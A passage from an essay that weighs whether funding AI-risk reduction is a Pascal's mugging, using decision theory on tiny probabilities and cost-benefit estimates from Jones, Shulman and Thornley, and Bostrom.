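The stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, but one of Thornley's readers pointed out that safety work can also cause a catastrophe. The reader wrote that most people in the field believe some respected projects increase the risk, and disagree only about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should count the chance of causing doom as well as the chance of averting it.

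Efforts to reduce AI risk could increase it in several ways. Persuading careful companies to slow down might let reckless ones finish first. Weak safety research might convince a company that a dangerous system is ready for release, and publicity about the power of AI might attract people who want to build it. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy has cited a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that concern about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI progress. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, but he thought the idea deserved more attention than it had received.

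Suppose that a researcher's work will change the risk by one in a million, and that they believe with probability *p* that it will lower the risk and not raise it. The expected number of lives saved is 8,000 × *p* − 8,000 × (1 − *p*), or 8,000 × (2*p* − 1):

| Probability that the work helps | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6,400 |
| 60% | 1,600 |
| 51% | 160 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 45% | −800 |

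Uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms can therefore remove nearly all of the expected gain, even when the work has a large effect. Someone who is 51 per cent confident that it helps could make the expected gain large again by counting future generations, but the gain would then depend entirely on a judgement that nobody can make to within one percentage point. That would be very close to what critics mean by a Pascal's mugging.

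When 10,000 people each have a tiny chance of reducing the risk, their combined chance is substantial. But if the field as a whole is making matters worse, each extra recruit will on average add to the damage. Possible harm is therefore a more serious objection than one person's small chance of making a difference, and it applies as much to a large programme as to a $10 donation. Voters can also be wrong about which candidate is better, but they can at least look at how similar governments have performed.

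### Judging the person or the effort

Yudkowsky held that a small share of a large effort is not a Pascal's wager if the effort itself has a fair chance of success. This test gives sensible answers in most of the cases above. The stranger's plan fails because the whole plan has almost no chance of working, while elections and aviation safety pass. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* similarly argues that people can't all be right to avoid important problems merely because each person is unlikely to make the difference.

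Judging each contribution separately is misleading because any precaution can look negligible if it is divided into small enough pieces. On one rough estimate for Britain, crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who did it every day for 60 years would have about a one in six chance of being hurt. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) describes a case where an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If they dismiss each defence because it probably won't make a difference, they launch none, even though launching them all would almost certainly have saved them.

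A good reply is that a researcher does not control 9,999 other careers the way a pedestrian controls all of their own crossings. One critic of Kosonen's argument asked why someone who cares only about outcomes should consider what the whole group could achieve, when they can only choose whether to join. One possible answer is that people should follow the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. A reader of Gelman's post defended voting this way, arguing that the result would be worse if all rational people stayed at home. Gelman preferred to calculate the effect of a single vote. That seems right for an individual decision, since a researcher can't use a rule about what everyone should do to work out whether the field already has enough people.

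Yudkowsky's test needs another condition, because a contribution to a promising effort may achieve nothing. If a field has plenty of money and lacks only good ideas, another $5 will not help, however likely the field is to succeed. One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that the relevant probability is the donor's own chance of having chosen an organisation without which everyone dies. The critic imagined a fundraiser who announces a 50 per cent chance that 10^30 people will die unless he gets a lot of money. The audience does not believe the 50 per cent, but pays anyway because the number of lives is so large. A fair chance for the whole effort therefore answers the Pascal's wager objection to a small contribution only if there is reason to think the contribution adds something like its share. That share can be too small to notice. If a project will succeed once enough people join, and the number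 required is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one whose joining makes it succeed.

Whether the chance of success is measured for one person or for the whole effort matters most to people who want to be fairly sure of making a difference themselves. The philosopher Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that such people should avoid work on extinction, because the chance that their own contribution makes the difference is "minuscule". She distinguished this wish to make a difference oneself from ordinary risk aversion, which is a concern about how badly things might go for the world. People who are risk-averse in that sense may have more reason to guard against extinction.

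Greaves and colleagues argue that people who each want to be sure of having an impact can end up doing less good together. Suppose that 10,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000. If they all play safe, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble, about 100 of them will succeed, and they will almost certainly save far more people, probably around 100,000. The example is less reassuring when applied to AI safety, because everyone is betting on the same event. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, their chance of preventing it is one in a hundred, compared with one in a million for each researcher alone. That is high enough to escape the comparison with Pascal's mugger, but there is still a 99 per cent chance that their work won't change whether the catastrophe happens.

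Whether the case is Pascalian therefore depends on the chance that the whole effort makes a difference, while an individual deciding whether to contribute should look at their own marginal effect. A high p(doom) is not enough reason to donate, because a donor also needs to know what a particular group would do with more money and how it might cause harm. A researcher has to ask the same about a job, and also who would take it otherwise and what else they could do with a 40-year career. Someone may have good reasons to choose a surer way of helping people, but a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference is a weak reason for a person who votes, since the chance that one vote decides an election is also very small.

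A government has a larger chance of making a difference than one person does, because it can direct much of the effort itself. If a safety law would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9, the legislature that passes it has a one in a hundred chance of preventing one, which is not negligible. Each legislator may cast only one vote among hundreds, but that is true of every law. A law that only moved the most dangerous work to a country with weaker rules would have no such chance.

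## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

The objection's last premise is a general rule that people should reject any argument in which enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability. Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have tried to state such a rule precisely. Every version has consequences that are hard to accept, but so does having no rule.

Without a rule for ignoring very small probabilities, a person can end up with fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines this as the view that any guaranteed good, however large, is worse than a gamble with a tiny chance of some finite good and otherwise nothing. The chance can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is above zero and that finite good is large enough.

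Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can prevent one death from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may fill the universe in the far future. This donation has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of making the research succeed and allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist. Funding the research has the higher expected value, and still would if the malaria charity could save a billion people. Wilkinson finds this conclusion deeply counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

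### One small step at a time

Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to accept fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach it without assuming that we should maximise expected value. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so it seems foolish to refuse. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night with a ticket that promised 10^50,000 years but had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

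The size of the steps does not matter. If each swap cuts the chance by 1 per cent and multiplies the prize enormously, the ticket passes through every probability that comes up in arguments about AI:

| Number of swaps | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|
| 0 | certain |
| about 230 | 10% |
| about 460 | 1% |
| about 1,375 | 1 in a million |
| 2,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| about 4,580 | 10^−20 |

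The argument has two premises. One is that a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The other is that "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of these premises.

Someone who gives up transitivity here holds that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the first is better than the last. The devil can then charge them a small fee for every swap, including a final swap back to the first ticket, and repeat the cycle, leaving them with the same ticket and less money each time.

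Giving up the other premise means refusing one of the swaps. At some point, a 1 per cent fall in the chance must outweigh any increase in the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Wilkinson admits that some people will not mind it much, but a second example from Beckstead and Thomas makes it harder to accept. A raffle ticket has one chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person might say that a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number would be no better. The example then changes the ticket in stages. After the first change, a winning ticket has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 999. After the second, those numbers become 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 changes the bad result saves nobody, so the ticket offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people. The timid person has to reject one of these changes, although each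 multiplies the likely benefit by ten and risks at most one life.

Timidity can also make a decision depend on things it cannot affect. If extra value counts for less as the total grows, the importance of helping someone today depends on how well life went in ancient Egypt, or in other galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that ending extreme poverty could matter very little just because many good things happened far away and long ago.

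The remaining option is to accept fanaticism, which leads back to Pascal's original wager. If a minute chance of a long enough finite life is better than any sure good, the same chance of an endless life must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they followed this reasoning, they would probably spend almost all their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value.

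Fanaticism also causes trouble when prizes are finite. The St Petersburg game pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. A player should therefore want to swap any prize they win for another game. The problem is worse in De Blanc's 2007 result, where an agent that sets no limit on value cannot rank its options at all.

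Wilkinson answers the charge of absurdity by pointing out how badly people judge small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe is too small to consider. They give less support for accepting a bet with a 10^−20 chance of winning, because people who wrongly treat 1 per cent as zero might still be right to ignore a probability 10^18 times smaller.

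Someone who rejects fanaticism may still be committed to it if they are unsure which theory of value is true. Suppose they handle this doubt like any other, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest assumptions, the person's utility function is then a weighted sum of the utility functions of the theories they take seriously. If even one of those theories sets no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, and the person is fanatical. They can avoid this by following only the theory they find most credible, but then their credence in the other theories has no effect on their choices.

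### Minute chances in ordinary acts

A fanatic does not have to meet a mugger to get into difficulties. In a dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), sends a descendant of Pascal to a pub, where a stranger wants a pint. The stranger claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery also makes vaccines, he says, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Pascal's descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. If humanity could otherwise look forward to ten quadrillion more lives on Earth, the calculation is:

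- chance that the story is true: 10^−9 × 10^−6 = 10^−15
- expected lives saved by a pint: 10^−15 × 10^16 = 10

The descendant objects that there is a 99 per cent chance humanity will die out early anyway. That still leaves an expected tenth of a life for £2, so he buys the pint.

The stranger then explains that every other choice carries the same kind of risk. Driving to one shop takes the descendant past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty that would prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that this shop has soothing blue packaging, which might calm some future leader who shops there. He hopes that such stories cancel out. The stranger answers, as Yudkowsky did in 2007, that they would have to cancel exactly.

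Balfour aims this at people who maximise expected utility, but it also counts against singling out AI safety as Pascalian. Donating to a malaria charity has some minute chance of changing humanity's future, and so does going to the shops. A special case for funding safety work requires evidence that its chance is far higher than theirs. A one in a million chance, if it is real, would easily be high enough. If the chance were 10^−20, it would be hard to show that a donation does more for humanity's survival than an everyday choice such as where to shop.

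### Treating small chances as zero

The most direct way to resist the mugger is to choose a threshold and treat any smaller probability as zero. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg game. The philosopher Bradley Monton revives it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly give themselves a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. Bets with a high expected value pay off on average over a long enough series, but a person lives only once and may never win.

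A LessWrong post, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to derive the threshold from the length of a life. It supposes that a stranger offers to create 10^100 happy lives and has a 10^−21 chance of keeping his word. Someone who accepted such an offer every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none was honored would be 0.999999999998. The post suggests ignoring any outcome too unlikely to be expected even once in a lifetime of similar deals. But it acknowledges that people following this rule would not wear seat belts, and it does not find a principled way to lower the threshold.

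Wilkinson replies to Monton that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, so some of their long shots may succeed even though any one person's probably won't. This is a good reply for moderately small chances. If a million people each take an independent one in a million chance of doing something wonderful, at least one of them will probably succeed. The reply is much weaker for a chance of 10^−20. If all 8 billion people took a bet with those odds every second for 60 years, they could expect only about 0.15 wins in total.

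A threshold also makes decisions depend on how someone describes a risk. One reader of the LessWrong post supposed that unhealthy food adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63 per cent. The same reader offered to run a lottery in which 9,999 of 10,000 ticket holders receive $1 and the other, chosen at random, must pay $20,000. People who ignore chances of 1 in 10,000 would all take a ticket, and the organiser would make $10,001. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that anyone who ignores improbable possibilities cannot avoid this dependence on how the possibilities are divided up.

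Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. A decision-maker ranks an option's possible results from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end whose combined probability falls below the threshold, though these can still break a tie. The million diseases now count, because the chance of a result at least that bad is 63 per cent.

But near the threshold, a rule of ignoring small probabilities is as strange as fanaticism. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, so a large enough prize at those odds is still better than any certain good. The rule also implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting small probabilities leads to either fanatical verdicts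 or cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context does not solve the problem.

People disagree about whether any threshold could rule out work on existential risk without also ruling out everyday precautions. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to think of a view that undermines the case for mainstream existential risk projects but not the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff. A driver can think of wearing the belt as part of a habit that lowers a lifetime risk much larger than the risk on any one trip. This is a fair way to distinguish a seat belt from a whole career, but it works less well for voting, because few people vote often enough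 to expect ever to decide an election.

### A limit on value

Another way to stop the mugger is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If the limit is L, a chance *p* of even the best possible outcome contributes at most *p* × L to the expected value, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. One reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* sketched a formula that does this smoothly, and a simplified version is:

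- value = L × tanh(total ÷ L)

The function tanh is almost equal to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when the input is large. If L is worth a trillion lives, the formula gives:

| Lives saved | Value, in lives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | about 8 billion |
| 1 trillion | about 762 billion |
| 10^16 | 1 trillion |
| 10^52 | 1 trillion |

With this limit, a 10^−20 chance of saving Bostrom's 10^52 lives is worth a hundred-millionth of one life. A one in a million chance of the same outcome is still worth a million lives. The result depends on L, which nobody knows how to choose. If L were worth 10^30 lives, the 10^−20 chance would be worth 10 billion lives, and the limit would no longer block the mugger's argument.

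A limit on value also changes choices that involve no small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, so the first bet is better. A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to defend, because it implies that at some point further suffering hardly matters.

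### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested in 2007, in reply to Yudkowsky's original post, that the mistake might be in the prior. If the fate of N people depends on a single person, only about one person in N can be in that position. Anyone who thinks they are in it should therefore start with a probability of no more than about 1 in N, a limit known as the leverage penalty. Before any evidence, the mugger's offer is then worth at most N × 1/N, or one life, however large he makes N.

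Enough evidence can overcome the penalty. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a claim to hold the fate of 10^52 people in one's hands needs about 173 bits to reach even odds. Seeing a coin land heads 173 times in a row would provide that much evidence that it always lands heads rather than being fair. People can get that much evidence, but nobody could ever collect the roughly 3 × 10^100 bits needed for a claim to affect a googolplex of people.

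Yudkowsky worried that no later evidence could overcome the penalty, a flaw he also found in other absurdly small probabilities. The penalty would even require people to reject a well-tested theory of physics if the theory implied that they could affect a googolplex of lives. But this problem arises only with numbers as large as the mugger's, and the numbers in arguments about AI are far smaller.

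The penalty does not apply to the baseline risk, since an AI catastrophe could happen without any one person being specially placed to prevent it. It does apply to someone who claims a one in a million chance of saving 8 billion people. That probability is 8,000 times higher than the penalty allows before any evidence, so the claim needs about 13 bits of evidence. Knowing that you are one of 10,000 people in the field, out of 8 billion worldwide, provides more than that, but you still need separate evidence that the field can change the outcome.

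### Stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) proposes that people should reject stochastically dominated options and may otherwise choose as they like. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, if two lotteries have the same odds and one has a bigger prize, the one with the bigger prize dominates. Hardly anyone disputes that dominated options should be rejected.

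The rule seems far too permissive. Saving one life for certain gives a better chance of saving at least one life than a 50% chance of saving 1,000 does, but a worse chance of saving at least two. Neither option dominates the other, so the rule appears to allow either. But people who care about the total amount of good in the world don't know how much there already is. Tarsney shows that when this background uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value often dominates. Dominance is harder to achieve when the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

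An example shows why. Suppose that a person's uncertainty about the rest of the world's value follows two exponential curves placed back to back, with an average deviation of *s* lives from the centre. Saving one life for certain shifts the whole curve up by one, which multiplies the chance of ending below any very low level by e^(−1/s). A long shot that succeeds with probability *p* leaves the curve where it was the rest of the time, so it can multiply that chance by 1 − *p* at best. The long shot can dominate only if 1 − *p* is no larger than e^(−1/s), which means:

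- *s* must be at least 1 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 1/*p* when *p* is small

A person is required to take a bet with a 1 per cent chance of winning only if they are unsure of the world's total value by about 100 lives. If the chance is 10^−20, they have to be unsure by 10^20 lives, and otherwise they may refuse the bet however large the prize.

Tarsney's rule therefore allows people either to accept or to turn down some long shots. But which ones they may turn down depends on how unsure they are about distant parts of the universe. A person who thinks that other galaxies might hold 10^25 lives, or none, could easily be unsure by more than 10^20 lives. With this curve, they would have to take even the 10^−20 bet if the prize were big enough.

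### Which claims about AI the rules reach

The table applies each rule to a choice between saving one life for certain and a small chance of saving 10^52 lives. "Counts" means the small chance is the better choice under that rule.

| Rule | 10% | 1% | 1 in a million | 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Threshold of 1 in 100,000 | counts | counts | ignored | ignored |
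| Value limited to a trillion lives | counts | counts | counts | ignored |
| Leverage penalty | counts, given 169 bits of evidence | counts, given 166 bits | counts, given 153 bits | counts, given 106 bits |
| Stochastic dominance (curve above) | counts if *s* exceeds about 10 lives | counts if *s* exceeds about 100 | counts if *s* exceeds about 1 million | counts if *s* exceeds about 10^20 |

None of these rules justifies ignoring a 1 or 10 per cent risk as too small. Under the leverage penalty, even probabilities this high require more evidence, but only when someone claims that the outcome depends on them personally. The penalty therefore does not apply to the median researcher's 5 per cent, or to a law with a 1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some of the rules would permit ignoring a chance of one in a million, the figure in the earlier example of a safety career, and others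 would not. Most would permit ignoring 10^−20, the reduction in risk that Bostrom called worth more than a billion lives.

Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold may still have to count a tiny reduction in a large risk. Suppose that a career lowers the chance of extinction from 5 per cent to 4.9999 per cent. If the threshold applies to the probability of outcomes for the world, extinction is far too likely to ignore with or without the career, and the reduction counts in full. The reduction can be ignored only if the threshold applies to the change in probability that one person makes.

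Thornley's stranger offers to fix God's coin. Heaven and hell are both 50 per cent likely whatever the passer-by does, so a critic who wants to dismiss the offer needs the second version. But under that version, nearly every vote in a presidential election could also be dismissed, and the problem of splitting returns, as in Kosonen's example of the many cheap asteroid defences.

A real case near the boundary arose around 2000, when physicists discussed whether a particle collider might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. The physicist Adrian Kent recalls in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) that colleagues resisted his point that they had to weigh the probability against the size of the disaster. Even an upper bound of 2 in 100,000 allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people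 then alive. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, nobody would have needed to investigate further.

Kent does not think that every such hypothesis should halt an experiment, and he takes Pascal's mugging seriously. Before acting on a small probability, he would want a trustworthy lower bound on it, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other dangers with an equally large product of probability and impact. Nobody can give a trustworthy lower bound on the chance that a mugger's story is true. The same problem applies to a donation said to lower the risk from AI by 10^−20, since no evidence could distinguish that figure from 10^−30, or from a small increase in the risk. One can reject both for that reason without deciding how small a probability must be to count as zero.

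## Whether the case needs future generations

The objection's second premise is that only astronomical stakes could make work on AI risk worth its cost. One way to test this is to leave out future generations and ask what a government should pay to protect its current population. Governments make similar decisions about road barriers and air pollution, using a figure called the value of a statistical life.

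### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists then say that the value of a statistical life is $10 million, though nobody in the group would sell their life for that sum. They estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at choices such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

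About 340 million people live in the United States. At $10 million each, a programme that costs $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of everyone's death by:

- $10 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) = about three in a million

| Cost of programme | Cost per American | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 | 0.3 in a million |
| $10 billion | $29 | 3 in a million |
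| $100 billion | $294 | 29 in a million |
| $1 trillion | $2,941 | 294 in a million |

If the baseline risk is 1 per cent, the $10 billion programme has to remove only about one part in 3,400 of it to be worth the money. That reduction is small, but nearly 300 trillion times larger than the 10^−20 that Bostrom thought worthwhile. Unlike his calculation, this one can easily come out against spending. If the whole risk from AI were one in a million, eliminating it would not be worth $10 billion to Americans. An advocate who counts only living Americans cannot raise the stakes above 340 million lives, and so cannot keep offsetting lower probabilities with bigger promises as a mugger can.

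### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the same method to justify a far bigger budget. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head of roughly $85,000. If the danger might arrive at any time in the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP while trying to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

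In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. Safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, but each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and is more painful to give up. At the best level of spending, the two effects balance:

- safety spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life

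Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption for an average American, who consumes $56,000 a year. With a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

Jones's baseline case is more generous about what money can do. The risk starts at 1 per cent, and spending can remove at most half of it. A full year's GDP would remove half of that half, so that, as Jones put it in a talk, the risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.75. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

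| Case | Best safety spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, and zero in 33 per cent because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

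These shares look too high even by Jones's own short calculation. Removing the entire 1 per cent risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP per person. Yet in the baseline case people spend 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, or nearly 1.6 years of GDP, and the risk falls only to 0.67 per cent. That costs each person about $134,000, for a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is that the model treats ten years of income as one unit but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so each life counts for about ten times too much. With both in ten-year units, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the usual median in surveys of researchers, the best level is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. The model can therefore still support very large budgets without counting future generations, but only if the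 risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than Jones's baseline assumes.

Jones repeats the same headline figures in the version later published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In a Stanford interview, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the right amount to spend is at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk that May, Jones (2026) called the short calculation incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending is, though he still thought the intuition correct. He also claimed, more modestly, that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. That spending would break even if it lowered the risk by about 3 in 100,000. Under his baseline assumptions it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 100,000, but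 a young field may have much better projects to fund first.

### Shulman and Thornley's test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley assume that money achieves much more. They consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take most of their risk figures from Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

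Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and expect them to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make the test hard to pass, they use the government's lowest value for a life, $7 million. They also assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits by 7 per cent a year:

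- fall in each American's risk of death: 0.1 points × 5/9 = about 0.055 points
- American lives saved, on average: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
- value: 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- value after ten years of discounting: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

Americans who are already alive would receive about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test without counting foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, and with a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

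The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence, and they judge that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the estimate means but gives no evidence that it is right. They expect about 20 times as much risk reduction for the same money as Jones's baseline implies, and neither figure comes from data.

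The items they list add up to about $320 billion, mostly for preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If a life is valued at $10 million, the AI spending would justify its cost by lowering the risk of everyone's death by three in a million, or by about eight in a million under their harshest assumptions. That is a much easier test than the one they set for the whole programme, but somebody still has to show that AI safety work can meet it.

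### Doubts about the value of a life

People who think researchers have exaggerated the danger, or invented their numbers, will reject the risk figures in both papers. A lower figure weakens the case for large budgets more than the case for small ones. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about 0.05 per cent per decade. At that level, a $10 billion programme would need to remove less than 1 per cent of a decade's risk to break even, but a $1 trillion programme would need to remove more than half of it.

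The value of a statistical life is also estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and it may not apply to much larger ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Jones allows for this by assuming that each further sacrifice is more painful than the last. This assumption makes little difference for a $10 billion programme, which costs each American $29.

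Extinction may not be equivalent to the sum of everyone's deaths, either. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in safety, and compares his figures with what the United States has spent on protecting itself from asteroids. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion lowered the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. At that value, the $10 billion AI programme would have to lower the risk by about 39 in a million to break even.

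However, asteroid budgets may be too small. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9 per cent of Americans opposed NASA doing this work, and suggests that voters find it hard to judge whether spending on such unlikely events is adequate. Countries can also leave the cost to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, because when one country slows its development, another that wants the economic benefits might speed up. The country that slowed down would then give up economic benefits without reducing its risk.

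Growiec and Prettner (2025) raise another problem for an argument from self-interest in *The Paradox of Doom*. People who expect humanity to die out have less reason to invest in anything with later benefits, including safety. If other dangers gave humanity a 2 per cent chance of extinction each year, a benefit 30 years away would have only about a 55 per cent chance of reaching anyone. Having children makes people more willing to invest in benefits that arrive after their own death, but it doesn't offset the risk of extinction, which would kill the children too.

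### What a delay costs

Reducing AI risk has drawbacks besides the money spent on it. The economist Danial Lashkari, in slides discussing Jones's paper, notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops (Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*). If advanced AI would cure diseases, slowing it down would mean more people die before the cures arrive.

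Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines this cost by considering only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligent AI that goes well would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when:

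- (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent

If AI would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit is 33 per cent. Bostrom is comparing an immediate launch here with never launching, and waiting may be better than either. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, though it is longer when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

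A simpler calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay must lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost while waiting. A reduction of one percentage point therefore justifies waiting about 15 months. Bostrom counted future generations in *Astronomical Waste* and calculated that the same reduction justified a delay of more than 10 million years.

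The 15-month figure is based on the assumption that AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, and there is no benefit otherwise, the justified delay is about 13 years. Bostrom wrote in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that he thought its implications worth investigating. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

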